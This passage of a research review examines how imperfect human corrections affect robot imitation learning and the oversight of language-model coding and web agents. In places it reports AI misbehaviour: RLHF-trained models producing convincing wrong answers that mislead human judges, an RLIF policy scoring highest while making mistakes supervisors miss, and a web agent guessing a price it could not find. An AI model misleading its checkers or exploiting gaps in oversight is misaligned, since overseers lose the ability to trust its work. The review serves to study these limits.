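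Zhu and colleagues measured delay from the policy's errors, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted steps from the start of the task. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction with the humanoid results, in which later takeovers were worse. In the second case, an immediate takeover comes before the arm has done anything wrong, so it produces an ordinary demonstration, much of which shows the arm opening a drawer it can already open.

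This is wasteful because the amount of expert data is fixed. Suppose the whole task takes 200 steps, the grasp lasts from step 90 to step 140, and engineers can collect 10,000 expert actions. If the expert always takes over at the start, the engineers get 50 recordings of the grasp. If the expert takes over at step 80, they get 83. If it waits until step 120, they get 125, but each contains only the last 20 steps of the grasp, so none shows how to begin it. The most useful takeover comes shortly before the policy becomes unreliable. Spencer and colleagues found much the same when they varied how readily a programmed expert stepped in.

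Zhao and colleagues also measured what share of the expert's actions both dealt with the part of the task that had changed and stayed close to a good reference run. The table compares three ways of collecting data on the drawer task with the changed grasp. The middle row used a rule that waited for a failure in place of a human supervisor.

| Expert data | Share of useful actions | Success after training |
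|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 25% | 42% |
| Takeovers after a failure | 13% | 35% |
| Takeovers timed by TimelyDAgger | 37% | 66% |

Average success across 15 combinations of task and policy followed a similar pattern, at 49% with complete demonstrations, 47% with takeovers after a failure and 70% with TimelyDAgger.

Takeovers after a failure were thus no better than demonstrations, although several robot studies found that human takeovers were better. This is probably because people usually step in before the task has failed outright, whereas the rule waits until it has. When a real robot had to plug in a cable, human-gated takeovers did beat complete demonstrations. TimelyDAgger beat both. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to late human takeovers, after which the expert had to realign the connector and try again. The cable experiment is weaker evidence because they report selected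 sequences of 30 trials.

### Adjusting the timing from the expert's behaviour

Engineers can't set the best takeover point in advance for every task, so TimelyDAgger lets the robot adjust it. The robot compares the policy's internal signals with those recorded during successful demonstrations and requests help when the difference exceeds a threshold. After each takeover, the software checks the expert's first few actions for two cues.

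- If the expert moves the robot back the way it came, the takeover was probably too late. The software lowers the threshold, so the robot asks earlier next time.
- If the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the takeover was probably too early. The software raises the threshold, so the robot asks later.

A reversal takes priority over agreement, because a policy may choose the right actions once the expert has undone its mistake. The software multiplies or divides the threshold by a fixed factor if either cue appears, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a factor of 1.1, three late takeovers in a row would lower the threshold by about a quarter. An adjustable threshold led to higher success than a fixed one on both tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared them.

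The cues depend on the expert acting purposefully from the start. If an operator pulls the robot's hand back while getting used to the controls, as XPENG's operators did, the software could count this as a reversal, and the robot would ask for help too early. If a person hardly acts at first, like Merat and colleagues' drivers, the software could count this as agreement, and the robot would ask for help later. With human operators, it might be safer to look for the cues only after the operator has settled in.

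### When to hand back

Returning control to the policy late wastes expert data just as taking over early does, so the system in *AutoIntervene* ends takeovers automatically. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background. The system returns control after two consecutive checks in which the scene looks like one from an earlier successful run and the proposed actions resemble what the robot did in that run.

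The tests used real operators and a two-armed robot, with 25 trials per task after training. The results are averages over seven tasks after two rounds of corrections.

| Additional data | Success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | – |
| Ten complete demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Takeovers started and ended by the operator | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| Takeovers started and ended by the system | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

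The automatic system achieved more than manual switching with about a third less operator time. It decided when takeovers began as well as when they ended, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from handing control back promptly. Shorter control periods can't be the whole explanation, because when the robot packed a towel into a box, the automatic system used more operator time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) and still produced a better policy (84% against 60%).

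Handing control back too early also causes problems. In a separate test, the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot failed to grasp its lid. The full system returned control correctly in all ten trials. A version that checked only whether the scene looked familiar, ignoring the proposed actions, returned control correctly after only 56% of its valid takeovers. Another system used the same threshold for starting and ending a takeover, so control could return to the operator almost immediately.

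Frequent switching also takes effort. *LazyDAgger* (2021) used a programmed supervisor to compare fewer, longer takeovers with more frequent, shorter ones. The longer takeovers reduced the supervisor's total burden even if each switch added only a modest delay. A person who needs several seconds to understand the situation may therefore be better off handing back control somewhat late than being called again a moment later.

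In a simulated task, *RaC* (2025) found that policies improved more efficiently when the run stopped at the end of a takeover than when the person handed control back to the policy. The paper's explanation is that the person's actions influence the later states, so the policy might never have reached them by itself. Ending the run avoids those states, but then no one can correct the policy in the later parts of the task until it reaches them unaided.

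### An expert that is never confused

A programmed expert may have information that the policy lacks. In the driving experiments by Gao and colleagues, the average time to collision hardly improved after the first round of training. The researchers suspect this was because the expert had complete information from the simulator, while the policy had only a front camera. Some of the expert's corrections may have responded to hazards outside the camera's view, which the policy could not learn to anticipate. A person watching through the same camera would not give such corrections.

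Experiments with a programmed expert also probably understate the harm from late takeovers by people. Zhao and colleagues assume that their expert can complete the task from any state in which it takes over. The experiments therefore capture the harm from what a late recording leaves out, but not the harm from a hurried swerve, a dropped object or a wrong decision.

The best moment to call a person is probably also earlier than the best moment for a program to take over. If a program should take over at step 80 and the robot makes ten decisions a second, a person who needs two seconds to take in the scene should be called at step 60. Engineers could then leave the first 20 steps after the call out of the training data, because they would mostly show the person hesitating or doing things the policy can already do. Those steps would take a little more of the operator's time but use none of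 the training budget.

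## Training methods that allow for flawed corrections

A programmed expert never hesitates or pulls the robot the wrong way, so a training method that works with one may still fail with a person. Some methods allow for people who respond late, start badly, choose poor actions or look away. Most of these still rely on the person to get something right, such as when to step in.

### Late feedback

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues later tested. The system learns to predict how a person would rate each action and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. Because ratings arrive late, it also has to work out which action each rating was for.

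TAMER shares each rating among several recent actions. It starts from a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, inspired by research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks (*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). An action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action (*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, 2021). *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extends the method to more complex tasks, treated all delays between 0.28 and 4 seconds as equally likely. An action that began 1.5 seconds before the rating and ended 1 second before it would get 0.5/3.72 of the credit, or about 13%. An action that began 0.2 seconds before the rating would get none, because people don't respond that fast.

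Most of the credit for any one rating therefore goes to actions the trainer wasn't rating. Over many ratings these errors partly cancel out, because the action that earned the praise is there every time while the actions around it vary. They don't cancel out if the same actions always occur together.

In *Deep TAMER*'s main test, nine people each had 15 minutes to train a system to play the video game Bowling. All succeeded, and six of the systems played better than their trainers. So people can sometimes teach a system to do something better than they can, at least when good play is easier to recognise than to produce.

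The method assumes that one distribution describes all of a trainer's delays. A second group of trainers in the same study used a distribution with an average delay of about 0.56 seconds, which would assign much of the same rating to different actions. Delays also depend on how much time people have, so a distribution that suits urgent moments may be wrong for calm ones.

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, a project with 96 robots, allows for late operator input in a simpler way. In its main training stage, operators only reset the scene and mark each run as a success or a failure. The software takes a three-second clip from near the end of each failed run, finds similar moments in successful runs, and trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. The clip leaves out the last third of a second of the run, partly in case the operator marked the failure late.

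### Unsteady first seconds

People often hesitate or overcorrect just after they take control, so one remedy is to leave those moments out of the training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does this in an earlier stage, in which people do correct the robots. The software uses a one-second sequence of 30 actions only if a person performed all of them, and it skips the first few possible starting points in each takeover.

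A four-second takeover contains 120 actions and 91 possible starting points for a fully human sequence. Skipping the first 15 leaves 76, and the policy never copies anything from the first half-second. With this setting, a takeover shorter than a second and a half would usually contribute nothing, so the rule would also discard the brief nudges of a very attentive supervisor. In Merat and colleagues' study, drivers' steering took far longer than half a second to settle. The right number to skip probably depends on the machine and the person.

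A second filter excludes the samples that the policy reproduces worst. In the batches the researchers inspected, about 5 to 10% of samples had unusually large errors. The researchers acknowledge that a large error doesn't prove the human action was wrong. A good correction may differ sharply from what the policy would have done, so this filter could remove some of the most useful labels along with the worst.

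The project's main results provide little evidence about either filter. The success rate for packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, but this happened in the later stage, when the robots were learning from their own successful runs.

### Wrong actions

Even the best action available in an emergency may be a poor one to copy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

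Their method therefore learns from the takeover itself. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to cause as few takeovers as possible. The person's actions stay in the data as examples of what each action leads to, but the policy gets no reward for repeating them.

The penalty falls on a single step, but training passes it back to earlier ones. If future rewards count for 1% less with each step, an action that always leads to a takeover 30 steps later has a value of −0.99³⁰, or about −0.74. A late takeover can therefore count against the original mistake, but only if the software has enough examples to learn the connection.

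Luo and colleagues tested the method mainly with programmed supervisors. In one version, the supervisor nearly always stepped in when the robot's action was clearly worse than a reference policy's, but it could then follow a much weaker policy itself. On average, the method did two to three times as well as the best version of DAgger, and the gap widened as the supervisor's actions got worse. The researchers also trained a real robot with a human supervisor.

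The method depends on people stepping in when the policy is doing badly. The highest reward a step can get is 0, so a mistake that the supervisor overlooks doesn't lower the score. A policy can therefore reach the highest score while making mistakes, as long as people miss all of them. If training had followed this rule on the Swedish test track, the 21 collisions in which drivers left the car to deal with the object would have scored as well as faultless driving, except where a driver took over at the last moment.

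RLIF also did poorly in a small test with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four participants supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. HG-DAgger, which copies every human action, learned more. RLIF's single penalty per takeover may provide too little information for such short training.

### How Q-OIL uses imperfect takeovers

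Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often inefficient, and then designed Q-OIL, a method that treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus (0.025 in the main experiments) for every step under human control. The bonus leads the robot to try similar actions more often, and it keeps them if they help it succeed.

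The difficulty is to keep the bonus from rewarding the mistakes that provoked the takeover. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the situation that follows, so a reward at the end of a task also raises the estimated value of the early actions that made it possible. A bonus has the same effect. If a mistake leads to a takeover, and the takeover brings bonuses, the estimated value of the mistake rises too.

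The effect can be large enough that a robot with a single value estimate learns to blunder. Suppose success is worth 1 and loses 1% of its value for each step taken to reach it, and a blunder leaves the robot 80 steps from success instead of 50. The blunder lowers the value of success by 0.99⁵⁰ − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.16. If the blunder also leads a human to take over for 20 steps, the bonuses can add up to about 0.45, which more than makes up for the loss.

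Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates:

- Task estimate: Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic estimate: Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is 0.99. The policy favours actions with a high optimistic estimate. Both formulas use the task estimate, which never includes a bonus, for everything after the current step. So the bonus raises the optimistic estimate of the human's action by 0.025 without raising that of the blunder before it.

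The bonus is small enough that the robot can eventually learn to act differently from the person. At 50 steps from success, a bonus of 0.025 is worth a delay of about four steps. If the human's action delays success by more than that compared with the robot's best alternative, the robot will choose its own action once the task estimate is accurate. Training also makes the policy imitate the human's actions, though with a low weight. As takeovers become less frequent, they make up less of the data, and the bonus has less and less effect.

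Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with a programmed supervisor. Success was stable when they used two estimates, but fell as the bonus grew when they used one. They also trained a simple program to cross a 20-by-20 grid with help from an unreliable expert. With one estimate, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck before reaching the goal.

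Q-OIL did better than the other methods with the four human participants, and also on a real robot arm with one supervisor, across three tasks. On two harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the researchers compared it with the same kind of training without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, compared with none, and poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30%. The supervisor also had to control the robot less during training (18% of the time instead of 25% in the backpack task).

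Q-OIL's advantage depends on how good the corrections are. It was largest with the weakest programmed experts, which succeeded in 42 to 58% of attempts, depending on the task. When the experts always succeeded, copying them worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. Q-OIL needs a reliable signal of success, and it gives the bonus to every human action, including the first hesitant ones. Overlooked mistakes should do less harm than in RLIF, because Q-OIL gives no bonus when the person doesn't step in and no reward when a run fails.

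### How ROVE selects the better recoveries

*ROVE* also uses estimated values to decide which human actions to learn from. As in Amin and colleagues' method, the value of a situation is roughly the negative of the number of steps still needed, and a failure subtracts 500 points.

The recordings contain good and bad recoveries from similar positions, which an ordinary estimate would average. If one operator finished in 40 steps and another in 100, the average would be −70, and a mediocre recovery of 65 steps would count as better than expected. ROVE leans towards the better outcomes by using this training loss:

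|τ − 1{V̂ < V}| · (V̂ − V)²

V is the current estimate, V̂ is the value suggested by a recording, and 1{V̂ < V} equals 1 if the recording did worse than estimated and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.9, an outcome better than expected gets a weight of 0.9 and a worse one gets 0.1. The estimate in the example rises to −46, so the 65-step recovery now counts as worse than expected.

The software compares each short sequence of actions with this estimate and labels the top 30% as good and the rest as bad. The policy learns from all the labelled sequences, and the software steers it towards the good kind when it acts, so a hesitant movement can stay in the data without being treated as an example to imitate.

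The 500-point penalty for the failure that made the takeover necessary comes when the operator has finished adapting to the robot's position. The hesitant movements before that point get low values because the penalty is still ahead of them. If the penalty came at the start of the takeover, these movements would count as part of a successful recovery. *ROVE* recommends marking the end of the adaptation too late rather than too early, since a late mark only loses some good actions.

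The project also tested a version of Amin and colleagues' method on the same robot data. This version treated every human action after the adaptation stage as good, and it did worse than ROVE on average across the two tasks. The two methods also trained their value estimates differently, so the treatment of human actions may not explain the whole difference. Over three rounds, ROVE raised success at putting bread into a toaster from 56.7% to 86.7%.

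ROVE can only favour good recoveries that someone has recorded. If every operator makes the same mistake, even the best recordings will contain it. The method may also fail to distinguish luck from skill, because a clumsy action that happened to end well raises the estimate just as a skilful one does.

### Inattentive supervisors

In robot-gated training, the robot decides when to request help, so people don't have to watch it all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests help when a state's novelty or risk exceeds a threshold. Novelty is how much several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, differ in the actions they propose. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. An engineer chooses a budget for requesting help, such as 1% of all steps, and the software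 sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states seen so far exceed it. The robot resumes control when its own proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I the number of human actions per takeover. In their user study, ten people played a card-matching memory game and stopped whenever one of three simulated robots needed help to place a ring over a peg. They made 7.9 takeovers and 179 actions on average with ThriftyDAgger, and 22.1 takeovers and 234 actions with SafeDAgger, an older method. If every switch cost 20 steps, the burden would be 337 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 676 with SafeDAgger.

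The three robots together completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. When participants gave up the game to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to intervene, the robots also completed 5.1, so watching several robots at once was clearly worse than responding to well-timed requests.

When a robot requests help, the person doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. But someone who was playing cards knows less about the scene than someone who was watching, and has to catch up first, like the viewers of Lu and colleagues' traffic clips. The burden formula counts the switch as lost time but doesn't account for how good the corrections are afterwards. Catching up was probably easier in the user study than in the traffic clips, because the scene contained few objects and the robots could wait for help. The user study measured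 completed tasks, and did not compare the corrections of people called away from the game with those of people who had been watching.

In a separate training test, a person corrected a single robot on the same task. The policy then succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 trials with ThriftyDAgger and in 57 with HG-DAgger. However, successful training runs contained about twice as many human actions with ThriftyDAgger (44 versus 20), so better timing may explain only part of the improvement. When a real surgical robot learned to route a cable, the two methods used similar amounts of human data and succeeded in 12 and 10 of 15 trials, a difference too small to show which method is better.

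Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that a robot's uncertainty is a poor guide to when people would step in. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front turned suddenly, and the uncertainty measure gave no warning although the supervisor saw a need to intervene. Later in training, the same measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the self-driving car could already handle.

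Their method, AIM, learns to predict the supervisor's decision. It trains a function on situations in which the expert has already acted, to give −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the robot's action if the two differ clearly. It then extends these scores to the moments leading up to such situations, so the robot can ask for help before a mistake. As the robot becomes more like the expert, fewer of its actions score +1 and it asks less often. With the same limit of 2,000 steps involving the expert, AIM reached 82% success in simulated traffic, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself.

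The expert in these tests was a program, and Cai and colleagues assume that it acts correctly. If a human supervisor always steered too far, the error would affect the policy, and AIM would also request help when the policy steered correctly.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assigns most corrections to other software. The system learns when to let the robot continue, when to guide it back to the path of a successful demonstration, and when to run a scripted routine based on the estimated positions of objects. It sometimes withholds help to test what the robot can do alone. Across five real tasks, the robots succeeded in 89.67% of trials with a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for a system that relied on an operator for corrections.

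A person still has to be ready to take over for safety, but is now watching a system that rarely needs them. People often overlook rare problems, as they did in the hazard experiment that the NTSB cites. Automated help reduces the amount of human correction in the training data, but the remaining corrections may be less reliable.

### Time pressure

Many robots can wait while a person works out what to do. XPENG's operators prepared for takeovers during a pause, which *ROVE* removes from the recording. In *RaC*, the person first moves the robot back to a state from which it can succeed, and then shows it how to continue from there.

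*RaC* trains the robot on both the return to a familiar situation, which it calls recovery, and the new attempt, which it calls correction. Two-armed robots trained this way were more successful at hanging up a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box, and needed less data, than robots trained on complete demonstrations or ordinary human-gated takeovers. Part of the benefit may come from letting the person correct a familiar situation instead of improvising in a strange one, but the comparison doesn't separate this from the benefit of learning to recover. Rewinding also doesn't work when a mistake can't be undone, such as a spilled drink, or when going back isn't possible, as with a car that can't reverse to its last good position on a motorway.

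A policy may also copy a recovery when nothing has gone wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, often saw this in policies trained on ordinary takeovers, and tried to have people intervene before the error. In their system, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's next 30 planned actions, covering 1.5 seconds, as a path through the room. A new plan appears every half-second. If the path leads somewhere wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the robot with a hand controller.

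The policy goes on planning while the operator steers. The software pairs each of these unused plans, A⁻, with the 30 actions that the robot actually carried out from the same position, A⁺. It assumes that the operator rejected every plan displayed during the takeover except the last one, which they presumably found acceptable when they released the trigger. Training then reduces

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

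where ℓ measures how badly the policy reproduces a sequence, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the training distinguishes the two sequences. The result is small when the policy reproduces the operator's actions much better than its own rejected plan. The policy thus learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

With five runs of corrections for each policy, PHIL had an average success rate of 70.3% with one type of policy and 76.9% with another. HG-DAgger, which was trained on ordinary takeovers, had rates of 44.0% and 57.8%. PHIL changes both when people intervene and how the policy learns, so Jiang and colleagues also tested each change separately. The table gives average success rates over their four tasks, with 25 trials per task.

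| Source of corrections | Copying the corrections | Preferring them to rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary takeovers | 37% | 31% |
| Takeovers guided by the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three ordinary runs and two with the preview | 52% | 12% |

Earlier takeovers hardly improved a policy that simply copied them, although in a separate test they reduced unnecessary recoveries about tenfold. Adding the preference training raised success to 54%. But copying a mixture of ordinary and early takeovers worked almost as well, and the preference training failed on this mixture. A supervisor who sometimes spots a problem in the preview and sometimes only afterwards might produce such a mixture, so PHIL may need more consistency than people can provide.

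PHIL also relies on the operator to hand back control promptly, because the software records acceptable plans as rejected if the operator holds the trigger for too long. A preview of 1.5 seconds helps only someone who is watching closely, since drivers in takeover experiments needed longer than that on average.

### Tests with people and with programs

Researchers have tested at least one remedy for each of these flaws with real people, though most of the tests were small.

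| Human flaw | Remedy tested with people | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Late ratings | Sharing credit among recent actions (*Deep TAMER*) | Nine trainers, one video game |
| Unsteady start | Placing the penalty after the adaptation stage (*ROVE*) | 20 trials of each version, one task |
| Poor actions | Bonus with two value estimates (Teegavarapu and colleagues) | Four people in simulation, one supervisor on a real arm |
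| Inattention | Requests for help (Hoque and colleagues) | Ten people, three simulated robots |
| Time pressure | Rewinding (*RaC*) and previews (Jiang and colleagues) | Three and four real tasks |

The evidence on inattention is the least complete. The experiments with people tested requests for help triggered by fixed rules about novelty and risk, while the tests of AIM's adaptive requests used only programmed experts. None of these experiments counted the mistakes that neither the robot nor the person noticed. Most of the evidence that RLIF can cope with poor corrections also comes from tests with programmed experts.

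Results from programmed supervisors can be misleading, because the choice of program affects which training method appears best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the six methods by their success with the four participants, then repeated the comparison with three programmed supervisors. The first stepped in when the robot had recently made little progress, a rule fitted to data from people, and produced exactly the same ranking as the participants. The second stepped in at random and the third when the robot's latest action was poor, and both produced different rankings. The third, which resembles the supervisor Luo and colleagues used to test RLIF, made HG-DAgger look better than it was with real people.

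## People correcting language models and software agents

Unlike a driver, someone correcting a language model can usually stop and read before deciding, but people still overlook a lot. In a 2026 experiment, programmers reviewed code that looked finished but contained a hidden defect, and they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects.

### What changes when the work can wait

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools. It takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a web page, then receives the result and chooses its next action. The language model is the policy, and the state includes everything so far in the run. An agent that starts looking for a bug in the wrong file can go off course much like a car that runs wide on a bend.

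A slow response usually does less harm here than in a car, because a badly edited file gets no worse while someone thinks about it. But it takes longer to understand what has happened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. At one action every ten seconds, a 45-minute stretch contains 270 actions for the supervisor to catch up on.

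Much of the work can also be undone. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, make up only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models. But if each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists these outside effects among the things that restoring an earlier state does not cover.

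### Judging a model's answers

The simplest way to correct a language model is to judge its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their approval, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high predicted approval. If people consistently approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the language model can learn to produce it.

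In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long stories and to programming problems were right. People had three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known solutions. RLHF training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

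This experiment did measure whether people's judgements were correct, but the training was unusual. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code for the story questions cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that predicted approval never received the story. Training could therefore reward persuasion but could do little to reward accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only one of the experiments and used no human judges. Wen and colleagues' results still show that a persuasive wrong answer can fool people who have several minutes to check it, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such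 answers.

People can also fail to recognise improvement. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model directly for correct answers. Its accuracy increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and people chose "unsure".

An answer's appearance may also affect whether people check it. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's analysis of nearly 10,000 conversations, users questioned the accuracy of results less often when the results looked more polished. The finding does not cover how well users checked.

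### Checking an agent's finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests missed in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they moved on once the tests had passed and they were satisfied.

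In one task, the code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The table shows how much progress people made on the hidden defects.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
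| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total fixed to 28. Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks could not have revealed the defect.

Once people had recognised a defect in this way, they usually fixed it. In the video-clip experiment by Lu and colleagues, people chose the wrong response to about a quarter of the hazards, even though the car ahead was plainly braking. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but programmers, unlike drivers, can test a correction before committing to it.

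People's confidence was a poor guide to whether a correction was needed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that reading for longer would have uncovered more defects.

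A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the decline may be much smaller than it looks. But the pattern resembles the Swedish experiment, where an earlier drift did not seem to make drivers more careful.

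Web agents are harder to check because their answers often have no automatic test. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could read a record of the agent's steps and search the web themselves. They averaged just under four minutes per answer, with a soft limit of five. Their verdicts were correct 73% of the time with the standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

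The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They were more confident about these mistakes with the new display (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the plan tends to hide the error.

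Noticing a problem did not always lead to a good correction either. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked the agent to compare prices at an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three people noticed the guess, but none arrived at the correct total.

### Approving one action at a time

Some agents request permission before they act, and the person can take as long as they like to decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

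Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The share that refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing bad could happen in a study, as some of the Swedish drivers did. People may well be more careful at work. But the fall within a session is harder to explain this way, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

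In ordinary use, people approve 97% of an agent's permission requests, presumably because most of the actions are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. Unlike the test with dangerous commands, these percentages don't show how often people failed to object when they should have.

The permission requests helped much less than the takeover request in Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, after which none of the 33 drivers hit the object. That request came once and meant that the driver was needed. People have little reason to read a request that comes before every action when nearly all the actions are harmless. A robot that calls its supervisor too readily could likewise give the supervisor little reason to pay attention to its calls.

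### When people step in

In Anthropic's study of everyday Claude Code use, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, and that they later switch to watching the agent and stepping in.

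Car owners seem to become less watchful as they get used to automation, so the rise in interruptions is encouraging. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which it makes more mistakes. Anthropic counted interruptions but did not assess whether they were correct, or how many mistakes people let pass.

People often interrupted the agent for reasons other than correcting it. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected something, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came when people had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. A training method that treated every interruption as a sign of a mistake would mislabel many of them, as it would mislabel drivers' takeovers for ordinary turns and lane changes.

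In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded each step the person and the agent took. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or overrule. The ten tasks that everyone shared took 8.7 steps and 117 seconds on average, of which the person accounted for 1.6 steps and 24 seconds.

Huq and colleagues found four styles of supervision:

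- Some people hardly ever intervened.
- Some intervened rarely and late, then finished the task themselves.
- Some intervened often and took turns with the agent.
- Some made short, fairly early corrections and then handed back control.

These differences would affect training. A method that treated inaction as approval would record the first group as approving of nearly everything. The second group would supply examples of how to finish a task, but no corrections of what the agent does after it regains control. The fourth group comes closest to the supervisor that human-gated training assumes.

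People intervened when the agent made errors, got stuck, or violated a preference they had not stated. Someone who asks for toothpaste may only realise that the brand matters when the agent chooses the wrong one. Their correction is right for them, but it would be a wrong label for someone who wants the other brand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their idea of a correct result while the agent worked, so shifting standards are a problem here too.

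It is hard to predict when people will intervene. Huq and colleagues' best model scored 0.30 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26.

Huq and colleagues did not score the interventions for correctness. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the system they used, measured the final result. People and the agent together completed 95% of tasks on five websites, with people taking 15.2% of the steps. The corrections were therefore good enough overall, but individual ones may still have been wrong.

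Researchers could test users' corrections more strictly by using public records of coding sessions to check how often a correction remains in the final code and how often someone has to reverse it. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from programmers who agreed to share them, and it had more than 229,000 user prompts by September 2026. It links each session to the resulting code and identifies which lines a person wrote and which the agent wrote. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of this collection with another source, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

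### Experts that finish an agent's attempt

A refusal or an interruption doesn't show the agent what it should have done. Recent methods for training software agents get that information from a stronger model instead of a person. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train agents to repair bugs in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*.

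1. The weaker model, called the student, starts on a bug.
2. After a random number of turns, up to 30, the stronger model takes over and finishes the task.
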